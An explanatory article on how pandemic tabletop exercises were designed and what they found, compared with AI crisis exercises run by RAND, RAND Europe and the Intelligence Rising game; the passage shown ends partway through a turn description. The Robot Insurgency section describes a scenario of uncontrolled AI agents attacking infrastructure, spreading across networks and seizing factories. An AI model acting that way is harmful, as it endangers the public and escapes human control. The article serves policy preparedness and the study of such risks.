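# Pandemic tabletop exercises as models for AI crisis exercises

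## How Dark Winter, Clade X and Event 201 were designed and what they found

A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people play assigned roles and decide how to respond to an invented crisis, without moving any real resources. Governments, health agencies and companies use these exercises to rehearse emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to practice in the field. Dark Winter (2001), Clade X (2018) and Event 201 (2019), three of the best-known examples, are about epidemics. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted Clade X alone and Event 201 with two partners, and its predecessor held Dark Winter with three other organizations. Research groups now run similar exercises on crises involving artificial intelligence (AI), and the pandemic exercises are the obvious comparison.

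In most tabletop exercises, the organizers write a scenario and divide it into turns. A facilitator runs the session, the players take roles and make decisions, and everyone else in the room observes. In each turn, the organizers give the players new information, called injects, such as a briefing, a memo or a news clip. The players make their decisions, and the story moves forward in time. Right after the exercise, the players step out of their roles and review what happened in a debrief, which American organizers often call a "hotwash". The organizers later write an account called the after-action report.

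In a wargame, players with competing aims make moves that change what happens next, and someone has to adjudicate, deciding by judgment, rules or dice what each move leads to. People use the term loosely, and *Dark Winter*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's web page on the 2001 exercise, uses both "tabletop exercise" and "war game" for the event. "Tabletop exercise" is the better name because nobody played the attackers, so no opponent could respond to the players' moves.

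Many exercises check whether an organization's own procedures work. This can be done in a drill, where staff carry the procedures out, or around a table. *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement* describes a tabletop exercise at the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency. Press staff used invented outbreaks of Ebola and bird flu to find out whether the procedures for each alert level worked and who was responsible for what. The organizers shared the scenarios two weeks ahead. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* draws on 31 such exercises, which US state and local health departments took part in between 2003 and 2006.

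The Johns Hopkins exercises, by contrast, were meant to educate senior leaders, policy specialists and the general public about gaps in policy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* contrasts this with exercises that test "protocols or technical policies of a specific organization". Eric Toner, the physician who led Clade X and Event 201, said in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, "Our exercises are primarily educational tools." That purpose explains much of the design, including the prominent players, the mock television news and the stories that end badly. An exercise of this kind succeeds if people leave worried and better informed, even if it doesn't measure how a government would really perform.

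### Dark Winter

Dark Winter took place on June 22 and 23, 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. John Hamre, president of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, came up with the exercise because he wanted to see former senior officials respond to a national security crisis that began with bioterrorism. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credits four people with designing, writing and controlling the exercise. Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier worked for ANSER (short for Analytic Services), a nonprofit research organization, while Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby came from the center's predecessor, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies. The Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City helped fund Dark Winter. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism*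 (2002), Hamre named the McCormick Tribune Foundation as a second funder and stressed that neither the government nor a contractor had paid.

The players acted as the National Security Council (NSC), where the US president and senior officials discuss security crises. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, David Gergen the national security adviser, James Woolsey the director of central intelligence and Margaret Hamburg the secretary of health. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists, one freelance and the others from NBC, CBS, the BBC and The New York Times, watched the meetings and questioned Nunn at a press conference. *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) gives the number of players as twelve, while the Center gives fourteen participants and 60 observers.

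The scenario begins on December 9, 2002, when the council is meeting to discuss Iraqi troops near the Kuwaiti border and the health secretary reports smallpox in Oklahoma City. The council meets again on December 15 and 22, as the count rises from 20 confirmed cases to 2,000 in 15 states and then to 16,000 in 25. Only a few facts about the disease matter for the policy questions: it passes from person to person, it kills about 30% of those who catch it, no treatment exists, and vaccination helps only within a few days of exposure. The last briefing projects three million cases and a million deaths by early February, assuming that cases rise tenfold with each generation of infection, an assumption other researchers later disputed. In *Dr. Peggy Hamburg testifies before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee*, Hamburg called the exercise a simulation of a "worst-case scenario".

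*Dark Winter* (2001), the exercise script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, shows that the players learned all this through four kinds of inject: briefings, memos, summaries of newspaper coverage and video news clips. The designers delivered many of the briefings themselves, in character. O'Toole played the deputy health secretary and chair of the Deputies Committee, the group of second-ranking officials who prepare choices for the NSC. Larsen played the deputy national security adviser, and Inglesby an assistant to the health secretary. These roles let the organizers steer the discussion without breaking character, since O'Toole's committee gave each meeting a list of questions to settle and, for the hardest ones, a set of options.

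In Dark Winter, memos went to individual players, so no one had all the information. The attorney general received a summary of the law on quarantine and martial rule. The intelligence director received reports of emptied villages around a suspected laboratory in Iraq, and the secretary of state received a list of other countries' vaccine stocks. Each had to decide what to share with the group. Other injects applied pressure to the players. At 9:30 on the first evening, a memo advised the president to address the nation by 10:00. During the second meeting, the national security adviser read out a statement from an invented governor of Texas, who had stopped all traffic from Oklahoma. Half an hour before the end of the third meeting, everyone received a copy of an anonymous letter demanding that US forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf within a week. The letter included a genetic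 fingerprint that matched the outbreak strain. The exercise ended before the players had decided whether to retaliate, and a 90-minute debrief followed.

### One decision in Dark Winter, from briefing to result

The vaccine decision is the best place to see how much the players could change. The country had 12 million doses, enough for about one American in 23, and expected no deliveries from a new order until 2004. In his scripted opening remarks Governor Keating said that he would like to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours. O'Toole then presented three options, each of which set aside 2.5 million doses for the Department of Defense:

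- **Directed vaccination.** Vaccinate only patients' contacts and key personnel in states with cases. This would leave 8.9 million doses.
- **Citywide vaccination.** Vaccinate everyone in Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia, plus contacts and essential workers who live elsewhere, and send 500,000 doses to further states when cases appear. This would leave 6.1 million, before any such shipments.
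- **Citywide vaccination with immediate shipments.** Do the same in the three cities, but send 125,000 doses to every state at once. This would leave 1.4 million.

Each came with arguments for and against. Directed vaccination would save vaccine and reach the people at highest risk, but health workers might miss some contacts, and most of the public would go without and be anxious. Vaccinating whole cities would create firebreaks against the disease, but the government could not afford to repeat it in many more cities. Shipping doses everywhere would let newly affected states move quickly, at the price of an almost empty stockpile and the loss of federal control over it. (The sums on the slide were slightly off. A remainder of 1.4 million fits shipments of 100,000 doses to the other 47 states; at 125,000 it would be nearer 0.2 million.)

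The script leaves out the players' decisions, but Nunn described them in *Senator Nunn testifies before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*. The secretary of defense demanded immediate vaccination for all 2.3 million military personnel, wherever they were. Nunn refused. The council reserved vaccine for health workers, police, firefighters and front-line officials, for the National Guard on the scene, and for troops in places where a further attack seemed more likely. It also ordered faster production and asked the secretary of state to look for surplus stock abroad. Of the three options, this is closest to directed vaccination, which would use the least vaccine.

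At the second meeting, set six days later, O'Toole briefed the players on the epidemic and on where the vaccine had gone. On December 9 and 10 the government followed the players' decision and gave vaccine only to contacts, essential personnel and the military, with 1.75 million doses for selected troops and the National Guard. But on December 11, under "growing political pressure", it released a million doses each to Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania, and by December 14 it had sent 500,000 to each of 12 affected states. Those nine million doses were three-quarters of the national stock, and they went out between meetings, when no player could object. Only 1.25 million doses remained, fewer than even the most generous option would have left on the first night, and these were gone by the third meeting.

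According to the abstract of the article by O'Toole and colleagues, the organizers worked the players' decisions into the exercise "to the extent possible", so that key decisions affected how the story developed and ended. The vaccine decision supports a weaker claim, because it apparently shaped the first two days of distribution and the military's share but did not prevent the shortage. The script contains only what the players received, so the organizers may have had other slides ready or rewritten these overnight. Yet the agenda for the second meeting began with the question "Given vaccine shortage, how can spread of smallpox be contained?", which would have been much less useful to a council that had eight or nine million doses.

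This is defensible for teaching. Real governors would press for vaccine, and the organizers wanted the players to face what Nunn called "the really tough questions" that come after it runs out: whether to confine whole communities by force, and who would feed them. But the exercise doesn't test directed vaccination, because the organizers abandoned that policy on the players' behalf after two days.

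### What Dark Winter found

The Center lists five findings. A biological attack could threaten vital national security interests. Existing organizations are badly suited to managing such an attack, with "fault lines" between levels of government and between government and the private sector. Hospitals, public health agencies and vaccine makers have no surge capacity, so they cannot expand quickly. Dealing with the media will be an immediate challenge at every level of government. Containing a contagious weapon will raise ethical, political, cultural, operational and legal problems.

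Dark Winter's findings match its goals almost one for one. Hamre told the House subcommittee that the organizers had set out to examine the effect on national security, relations between federal and state government, decisions under scarcity, communication with the public, and the ethical and moral issues. The organizers had therefore fixed the subjects of the findings in advance, and for some findings the content as well. Inglesby's first briefing told the players that the health care system had no surge capacity, and its notes expressed doubt that hospitals could sustain even a 10% increase in patients, so the players did not discover this problem through the exercise. American hospitals may well have lacked surge capacity in 2001, but the evidence for that lies outside the exercise.

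Other findings came more from what the players did. Hamre reported "a major divide" in the council between people who thought at the national level and those who understood how states would respond. The organizers had built conflicts of this kind into the exercise, but the former officials took sides on their own. O'Toole and colleagues based their lessons on the players' comments and decisions, and on their later testimony and interviews. The first lesson is that leaders are unfamiliar with the character of bioterrorist attacks, the policies available and their consequences. The exercise is evidence for this lesson because all the players had held high office and many knew from experience how the NSC worked, though there were only a dozen of them.

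### Clade X

Clade X ran from nine to five on May 15, 2018, in a Washington hotel. Toner led the team, which included Inglesby, Larsen and Crystal Watson, a public health researcher at the Center. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, funded the exercise. Nearly 150 invited guests attended, and anyone could watch the livestream on Facebook. Inglesby, by then the Center's director, described the purpose in HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* as "experiential learning" for new decision-makers in the Trump administration.

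Ten players acted as US government leaders in a series of NSC meetings. This time O'Toole was a player, as secretary of homeland security, and Hamburg again played the health secretary. Jim Talent, a former senator, played the secretary of defense, and Julie Gerberding, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), played the CDC director. The players also included Susan Brooks, who was then a member of the House of Representatives.

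In the Clade X scenario, a splinter group that wants to reduce the human population engineers and releases a new virus. The virus is only moderately contagious and moderately lethal, but it spreads through the air, many carriers have mild symptoms, and a vaccine will probably take more than a year. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) puts the final toll at 150 million deaths within a year, including 15 million in the United States.

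The Clade X slides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018) follow a stricter routine than Dark Winter's. The exercise has four meetings, dated May 15, June 1, June 17 and September 15. In each, the players watch a clip from a fictional news channel, hear a staff briefing, and then discuss a question on the screen, usually one that calls for a yes or no. The questions include whether the president should suspend air travel from Germany and Venezuela, whether the federal government should take over a quarantine in Massachusetts, what should happen to hospitals that refuse patients, and whether troops should go to Jordan, where terrorist groups have taken a city in the middle of an outbreak. The briefings describe the drawbacks of each choice. For example, 65% of the public supports suspending travel, but doing so would violate international agreements and affect a country with which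 the United States does $170 billion in annual trade.

In Clade X, the president never appears. The players give advice, and the next meeting begins with news of what the president did. After the first meeting, he suspended travel for four weeks and decided against sending medical aid to Venezuela. After the third, he sent a brigade to Jordan, where many of the soldiers died of the disease. The question about Massachusetts resolved itself when the governor agreed to continue the quarantine. The slides contain only one outcome for each question. This works because the president is not a player, so the organizers can have him reject the players' advice without contradicting anything they decided. In Dark Winter, Nunn played the president, and the organizers had to have nine million doses sent out without his knowledge.

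Vaccine allocation came up again at the end. The players could give priority to people with key functions in society, such as health workers and the military (29.5 million people), or to those most likely to benefit, such as the old, the very young and pregnant women (85 million), or they could hold a lottery. At one dose per person and an expected initial output of five million doses a month, vaccinating the first group would take six months and the second seventeen. The next slide is the epilogue, so the players argued about principles without having to deal with the consequences of their choice in a later turn.

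The Center presented six policy goals at the end of the exercise. The United States should be able to make new vaccines and drugs within months, and should help build a strong global health security system. It needs a national public health system that can manage a pandemic, and a plan for using all its health care assets during one. It should also have an international strategy for addressing research that increases pandemic risks, and prepare the national security community for infectious disease emergencies.

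The slides present the six goals before the debrief. On the same day, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced that its team would summarize the main points of the players' unscripted discussions in the weeks ahead. The goals are therefore the organizers' own policy agenda, which the scenario illustrated, rather than conclusions that the players reached. They may still be right, and the exercise is easy to reuse because its message does not depend on who is playing. In January 2019 the Center ran Clade X again with six members of a CSIS commission, three of them members of Congress, and two senior administration officials, according to CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019). NTI's *Risky Business* mentions a shortened version for congressional staff.

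### Event 201

Unlike the earlier exercises, Event 201 was set outside government. The Center held it in a New York hotel on October 18, 2019, with the World Economic Forum, which promotes cooperation between business and government, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Toner again led the team, with Watson and Tara Kirk Sell as the Center's co-leads, and Inglesby facilitated. The Open Philanthropy Project again funded the work. The name comes from an estimate that the world has about 200 epidemic events a year and, in the organizers' account, the 201st becomes a pandemic.

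Event 201 lasted three and a half hours, less than half the length of Clade X. Its 15 players came from business, government and public health, and played their real or former professional roles, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019). Among them were George Gao, head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention; Avril Haines, a former US deputy national security adviser; Lufthansa's head of crisis management; and a vice president of Johnson & Johnson. Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* calls the group a "Pandemic Emergency Board". The board could only make recommendations, which suited players who in real life would have had to persuade one another.

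The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* describes a new coronavirus that passes from bats to pigs to people, starting on farms in Brazil. People with mild symptoms spread it, cases double every week at first, and no vaccine can be available in the first year. The scenario ends after 18 months, with 65 million people dead. COVID-19 emerged within weeks of the exercise, and many people have since compared the two.

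Players in Clade X had to make a series of decisions, while those in Event 201 discussed four topics: medical supplies such as vaccines and drugs, trade and travel, finance, and communication. News broadcasts and live staff briefings introduced each discussion. The organizers had recorded the broadcasts beforehand, so the news could not reflect what the players recommended. About 130 guests watched in the room. The public livestream carried the videos and briefings but, according to the announcement, not the discussions at the table. The Center later posted recordings of those discussions.

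Seven recommendations followed in January 2020, when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its two partners issued them as a joint call to action:

1. Governments, international organizations and businesses should plan now for how to use companies' capabilities, such as logistics, in a pandemic.
2. They should enlarge internationally held stockpiles of vaccines and drugs.
3. Countries and transport companies should keep travel and trade going.
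4. Governments should put more money into developing vaccines, drugs and tests, and into making them fast and in quantity.
5. Business should recognize what pandemics cost and argue for better preparation.
6. International organizations should give priority to reducing the economic damage.
7. Governments and companies should develop ways to counter false information before the next pandemic.

All seven of Event 201's recommendations call for the public and private sectors to cooperate or for one to support the other. Three days before the event, the Center had announced that the exercise would illustrate the cooperation required from business, government and public health leaders. As with Clade X, the hosts wrote the recommendations and the players did not have to agree to them. The players, who would have to keep aircraft flying or explain shortages in a real pandemic, contributed practical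 detail that appears more in the recordings than in the recommendations.

| Design choice | Dark Winter (2001) | Clade X (2018) | Event 201 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated body | National Security Council | Meetings of US leaders convened by the NSC | International advisory board |
| Players | 12 to 14, mostly former officials | 10 prominent figures in security or health | 15 leaders from business, government and public health |
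| Final say | "President" at the table | President offstage | None; the board recommends |
| Session length | An evening and part of the next day | One day | 3.5 hours |
| Time covered by the story | About two weeks | About a year, with epilogue | 18 months |
| Turns | Three meetings | Four meetings | Four themed discussions |
| Injects | Briefings, individual memos, press summaries, video | Video, staff briefings, questions on screen | Recorded news, live staff briefings |
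| Effect of players' choices on the story | Some details; the shortage came anyway | One published outcome per question | None on the recorded news |
| Audience | 60 observers | Nearly 150, plus livestream | Nearly 130, plus partial livestream |
| Published result | Five findings | Six policy goals | Seven recommendations |

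## Running a simulated cabinet meeting on an AI crisis

RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, runs the AI exercises that most resemble Dark Winter and Clade X. In its "Day After AGI" series, players take the roles of senior national security officials, hear about an AI emergency and work out what the president should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, though definitions differ. A session lasts two hours, and RAND repeats each scenario with new players. RAND based the series on its own method rather than on the Johns Hopkins exercises. It developed that method for questions about nuclear weapons and published it eight years before Dark Winter.

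### The Day After method

*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the original exercises, which RAND ran for the US Air Force to explore how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect American strategy. The 239 participants included officials, military officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president, in a meeting like one officials might hold just before seeing him. On "The Day Of", they faced a sudden change in the nuclear balance. On "The Day After", someone had used a nuclear weapon. The scenario then moved back months or years to "The Day Before", and the group considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. Each step ended with a memo to the president.

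The researchers had considered several other methods. A literature review would have covered only the few people who publish, interviews would have taken too long, and a questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also rejected a wargame between a US team and a new nuclear power. Each game might have unfolded differently, making it hard to compare the players' strategies, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from watching the players. RAND's AI exercises still follow this reasoning by giving every group essentially the same story, so the researchers can compare the groups' responses.

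In 1995 RAND applied the method to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes how the team ran a scenario about a conflict with Iran six times over five months, revising it along the way. One problem was that the United States might not know when it was under attack, by whom or how. The same problem dominated one of RAND's AI exercises thirty years later.

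Pandemic planners have also used this method. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, Dausey and Moore (2014) describe 12 exercises on pandemic influenza, held between 2006 and 2008 with 558 participants from Southeast Asia, the Middle East and East Africa. For a fuller account of the method, they refer to the article on exercises in US state and local health departments cited in the previous section. The influenza exercises were much larger and longer than the AI sessions, averaging 47 participants and nearly ten hours. Facilitators led the discussion through topics such as disease surveillance and communication, and participants had to make concrete decisions on each before moving on.

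Participants filled in rating forms at the end of six of the influenza exercises, and between 82% and 100% planned to use what they had learned. They were least likely to agree that the exercise had identified important gaps in preparedness (50% to 77%). Dausey and Moore suggest several reasons: a discussion doesn't directly test operations, time is short, people disagree about what counts as a gap, and in some countries participants may have been reluctant to criticize their government. The first three apply just as much to a two-hour session on AI.

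### A session from start to finish

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with the other RAND reports in the series, describes how a Day After AGI session works. RAND invites 10 to 16 people for their careers and knowledge, and they don't have to prepare. In most of the published exercises they play the Principals Committee, which is the National Security Council meeting without the president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. Players represent their department's interests but needn't imitate the real officeholder. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today except where the scenario specifies a change.

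In the first turn, the players receive intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. An expert briefs them and answers questions. The facilitator leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, which of the options prepared by the players' fictional staffs it should choose, and what might go wrong. The players then advise the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the group has another briefing and discussion. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some sessions add backcasting, a version of the old "Day Before" step in which players consider what the government could have done in advance.

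The research depends on the note-takers, who listen for the issues on which the players' judgments depend, the capabilities the players wish the government had, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, they would want ready. Note-takers also write down needs that the discussion only implies. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish one after-action report on all of them.

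RAND chose these three things because it expects governments to make much of their AGI policy in response to crises, when there is little time to think. If players keep asking a question that nobody can answer, someone can start working on it before a crisis happens.

### Robot Insurgency: who is attacking?

The Robot Insurgency report of October 2025 covers four runs of the exercise. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that act on their own, and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer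 systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
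| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

These responses are incompatible. A government that mobilizes against China can hardly ask it for close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could alienate the partner the United States needs most. The players therefore wanted the government to be able to trace such attacks quickly. They also proposed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous machines.

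The call for better attribution partly reflects the exercise's design. The organizers withheld the attacker's identity and made how to respond to that uncertainty one of the first turn's decisions, so the players were bound to discuss it. A planner can make more use of the players' own points about which responses conflict and which can go ahead before anyone knows who the attacker is.

Something similar happened with shutting down machines. The scenario introduced the idea, since the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems in the first turn. But all four groups questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown, and they asked for something narrower. They wanted to know which systems were most at risk and how to work with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad, to switch them off. They had no list of the most vulnerable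 infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some players proposed building physical switches into the machines. In two runs, participants in the backcasting discussion raised concerns about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. RAND's players in 1995 had been more dismissive, and broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defense.

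Smith and colleagues report that all four groups wanted a way to strike back at the agents, backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care, and cooperation with China. Players suggested setting up a private channel with China in advance. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to keep developing AI for cyberdefense during an attack. Players also wanted to be able to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, probably with help from AI companies, where most of the experts work. Two groups wanted a plan for communicating with the public, but players in both disagreed about what to say. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

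Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks, so the government would need another secure way to communicate. Yet almost everything else the players recommended depended on officials reaching companies, allies and the public. The number of groups that raise a point shows how readily it comes to mind, not how much it matters, so a designer should read the rare suggestions as carefully as the common ones.

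RAND's figures add up to 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts. All 11 players in one run were officials, while 9 of the 12 in another were junior analysts. The groups were quite different, which is a reason to take seriously any point that came up in all four runs. But the runs were not fully independent, because all the groups worked with much the same scenario and the same kinds of options, and RAND made small changes between runs to sharpen the discussion.

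The first report in the series, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and then a US company announces it has crossed what it regards as the AGI threshold and asks the government for support. Here too, players based their advice on a judgment that nobody could check during the meeting. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action. Those who worried more about the safety of the technology were willing to give up some of the US lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

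### Viral Uplift: when the AI crisis is a pandemic

Viral Uplift applies RAND's exercise format to a pandemic, the subject of the Johns Hopkins exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, a mix of senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, players must respond to a global pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

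The players' advice depended on four issues. They debated whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also debated when the United States should escalate and what would deter an opponent, and how much scientific and commercial progress it should sacrifice for security. These last questions would be familiar to the players of Clade X, who also dealt with an engineered virus and had a policy goal about risky research.

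The players put better biological surveillance and early warning first among the capabilities they wanted. They also wanted to monitor the spread of biological weapons and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning would help against any serious outbreak, whether or not AI was involved. That makes it a safe investment, but it also means that the top priority from ten exercises on AI gives a government little guidance on AI itself. A designer who wants answers about AI policy may need to limit the session time spent on the disease, because a pandemic brings many urgent problems of its own.

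By contrast, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held a single exercise on the same theme with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. In the scenario, extremists use AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. The players were senior international leaders from government, industry, academia and think tanks (NTI, 2025). NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* says the main lesson is that such misuse is a plausible near-term risk and that the time to act is now. But the scenario assumed the misuse, so the exercise can't show how likely it is. At most, it can show that experienced leaders found the story credible, and draw influential people's attention to the problem.

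### Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe used the method with three European governments in a joint program with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on one session each with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials of the kind who would handle a real crisis played members of the cabinet. The groups were somewhat larger than in the American series.

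The scenario is less dramatic than Robot Insurgency but more politically awkward. Criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. Acting against the company would mean admitting the government's own failure and damaging a national asset, but the attacks will continue if the cabinet waits. The cabinet also has no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks, so it must rely on what the company chooses to tell it.

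In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and pressuring FlowGPT's maker no longer solves the problem. This is a good use of a second turn. In Robot Insurgency, players learn from the new information who is attacking, while in the European scenario they lose the tool they were most likely to rely on and have to find out how much of their plan depended on it.

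The officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding, because they had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. They wanted governments to set such thresholds in advance. The exercise supports this recommendation, since the delay occurred while the officials were taking part. The scenario made the delay more likely by starting with attacks that could be mistaken for a routine problem, but a real crisis might well start that way too.

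The officials also prioritized reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are, and independent technical staff who can evaluate AI models. They wanted developers to share information regularly, and saw public funding and government purchases as a way to secure that sharing. They preferred giving the most exposed organizations specific, practical advice over issuing general warnings or staying silent. They considered international cooperation necessary but too slow to negotiate during the crisis, so they wanted arrangements that countries could activate quickly. They had not settled how widely to share threat intelligence. Some proposals limited it to a small circle of trusted allies, while others shared it widely, even with potential adversaries.

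### Many short sessions or one large event

Short sessions are easier to fill because busy officials can spare two hours more readily than a day, and they have nothing to read beforehand. Rich Girven, a co-author of the Viral Uplift report, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. With that many sessions, one forceful player or unusual group affects the results less than in Dark Winter, which ran once with about a dozen players.

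Repeating the exercise also lets the organizers change one thing and see its effect. Smith and colleagues plan further runs of Robot Insurgency where the players can trace the attack quickly, or where the country has already protected its infrastructure better. If the players still can't agree on a response once they know who attacked, attribution was not the main obstacle. RAND may also give players a finished playbook and ask them to find its faults. Both methods would provide stronger evidence than asking people what they would like to have, but neither is practical with an event that takes months to stage.

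A two-hour session works better for discovering which questions divide people than for answering them. With 12 or 13 players, each has at most ten minutes to speak, and briefings reduce that further. That is enough time to state a position and hear objections, but hardly enough to work out how a government would switch off thousands of machines. Dark Winter used its longer schedule to wear its players down with private memos, a press conference and a shortage that grew from one meeting to the next. The influenza exercises gave each topic between 30 and 90 minutes.

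The public also learns less from short sessions. Anyone could watch Clade X and hear a former senator argue with a former CDC director. Outsiders can only read about RAND's sessions in a report that attributes views to "participants", so they depend on the analysts' selection and can't tell whether an idea came from a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst. One large event with well-known players is better for alarming legislators or getting journalists to write about a neglected danger, while repeated short sessions are better for finding out what a government needs to prepare. An organization with enough money could use a dozen short sessions to find the hardest decision, then build a public event around it.

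RAND makes only modest claims about the results, and Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In 1993 Millot and colleagues wrote that their findings had no statistical relevance and that other policy options might exist, though they believed they had found the main schools of thought in Washington. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and their list of capabilities incomplete. They put off judging which policies are best until RAND has run a scenario many more times.

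The fixed story also limits what players can learn. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents spread during the week between the two turns no matter what the players advised. A group that recommended immediately isolating data centers faces the same disaster as a group that recommended threatening China. The facilitator can ask both groups whether they regret their advice, but neither group learns what its advice would have achieved.

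## Running a game in which the players' moves change the outcome

In Intelligence Rising, teams playing governments and AI companies compete over ten or more years of simulated AI development. Each turn, a facilitator decides the results of their moves, and the players find out what those results are. "Wargame" is a better name for it than "tabletop exercise", the term its designers use.

### From free-form role-play to a charity

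The game began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge tried out a role-play on the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's web page about the game, says that the session "did not end well". Over the next two years Avin developed the idea with James Fox, an Oxford computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, now a professor at Wichita State University.

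*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the free-form version, players usually chose their own roles and could do anything they could think of. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator. Players had to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one in ten of their actions was supposed to be something they gave only a 10% chance of happening. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a fairly contented public living on a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had developed AGI, and sources in the story were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

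Because of this freedom, results depended heavily on what the facilitator believed about AI and politics, and the stories differed so much that Avin and colleagues had trouble finding patterns in them. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in September 2019, they and a wider group of collaborators turned the role-play into a structured game with fixed teams and rules for AI research. They held a second workshop in February 2020 and began testing an online version that April. In-person games resumed in 2022, the same year a new charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the project. The charity is small, with three trustees and two volunteers listed in its Charity Commission register entry, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*.

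CSER describes five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. A standard session has 4 to 12 players and takes about four hours. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the team has a version that takes about three hours, but Gruetzemacher said of efforts to shorten the game that "it just doesn't work". He also found that online players lost interest or started answering email. The game's length is a problem because the team would like to reach senior officials in Washington, and RAND asks such officials for only two hours.

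The format has still spread. *Science 2030*, a Google DeepMind essay by Brammer, Vora and colleagues, reports more than 250 participants and says the company wanted to help design a similar game about AI's effects on science. Google DeepMind, the charity and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented that game at a festival in June 2026 (SXSW London, *Decision-Making at the Edge*, 2026).

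### One turn, move by move

The structured game normally has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. The designers' introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. By 2025, Axios named OpenAI and DeepSeek as possible companies. Each turn covers two years and has four steps:

1. **Negotiation.** The teams talk to one another and make deals, which they may or may not keep.
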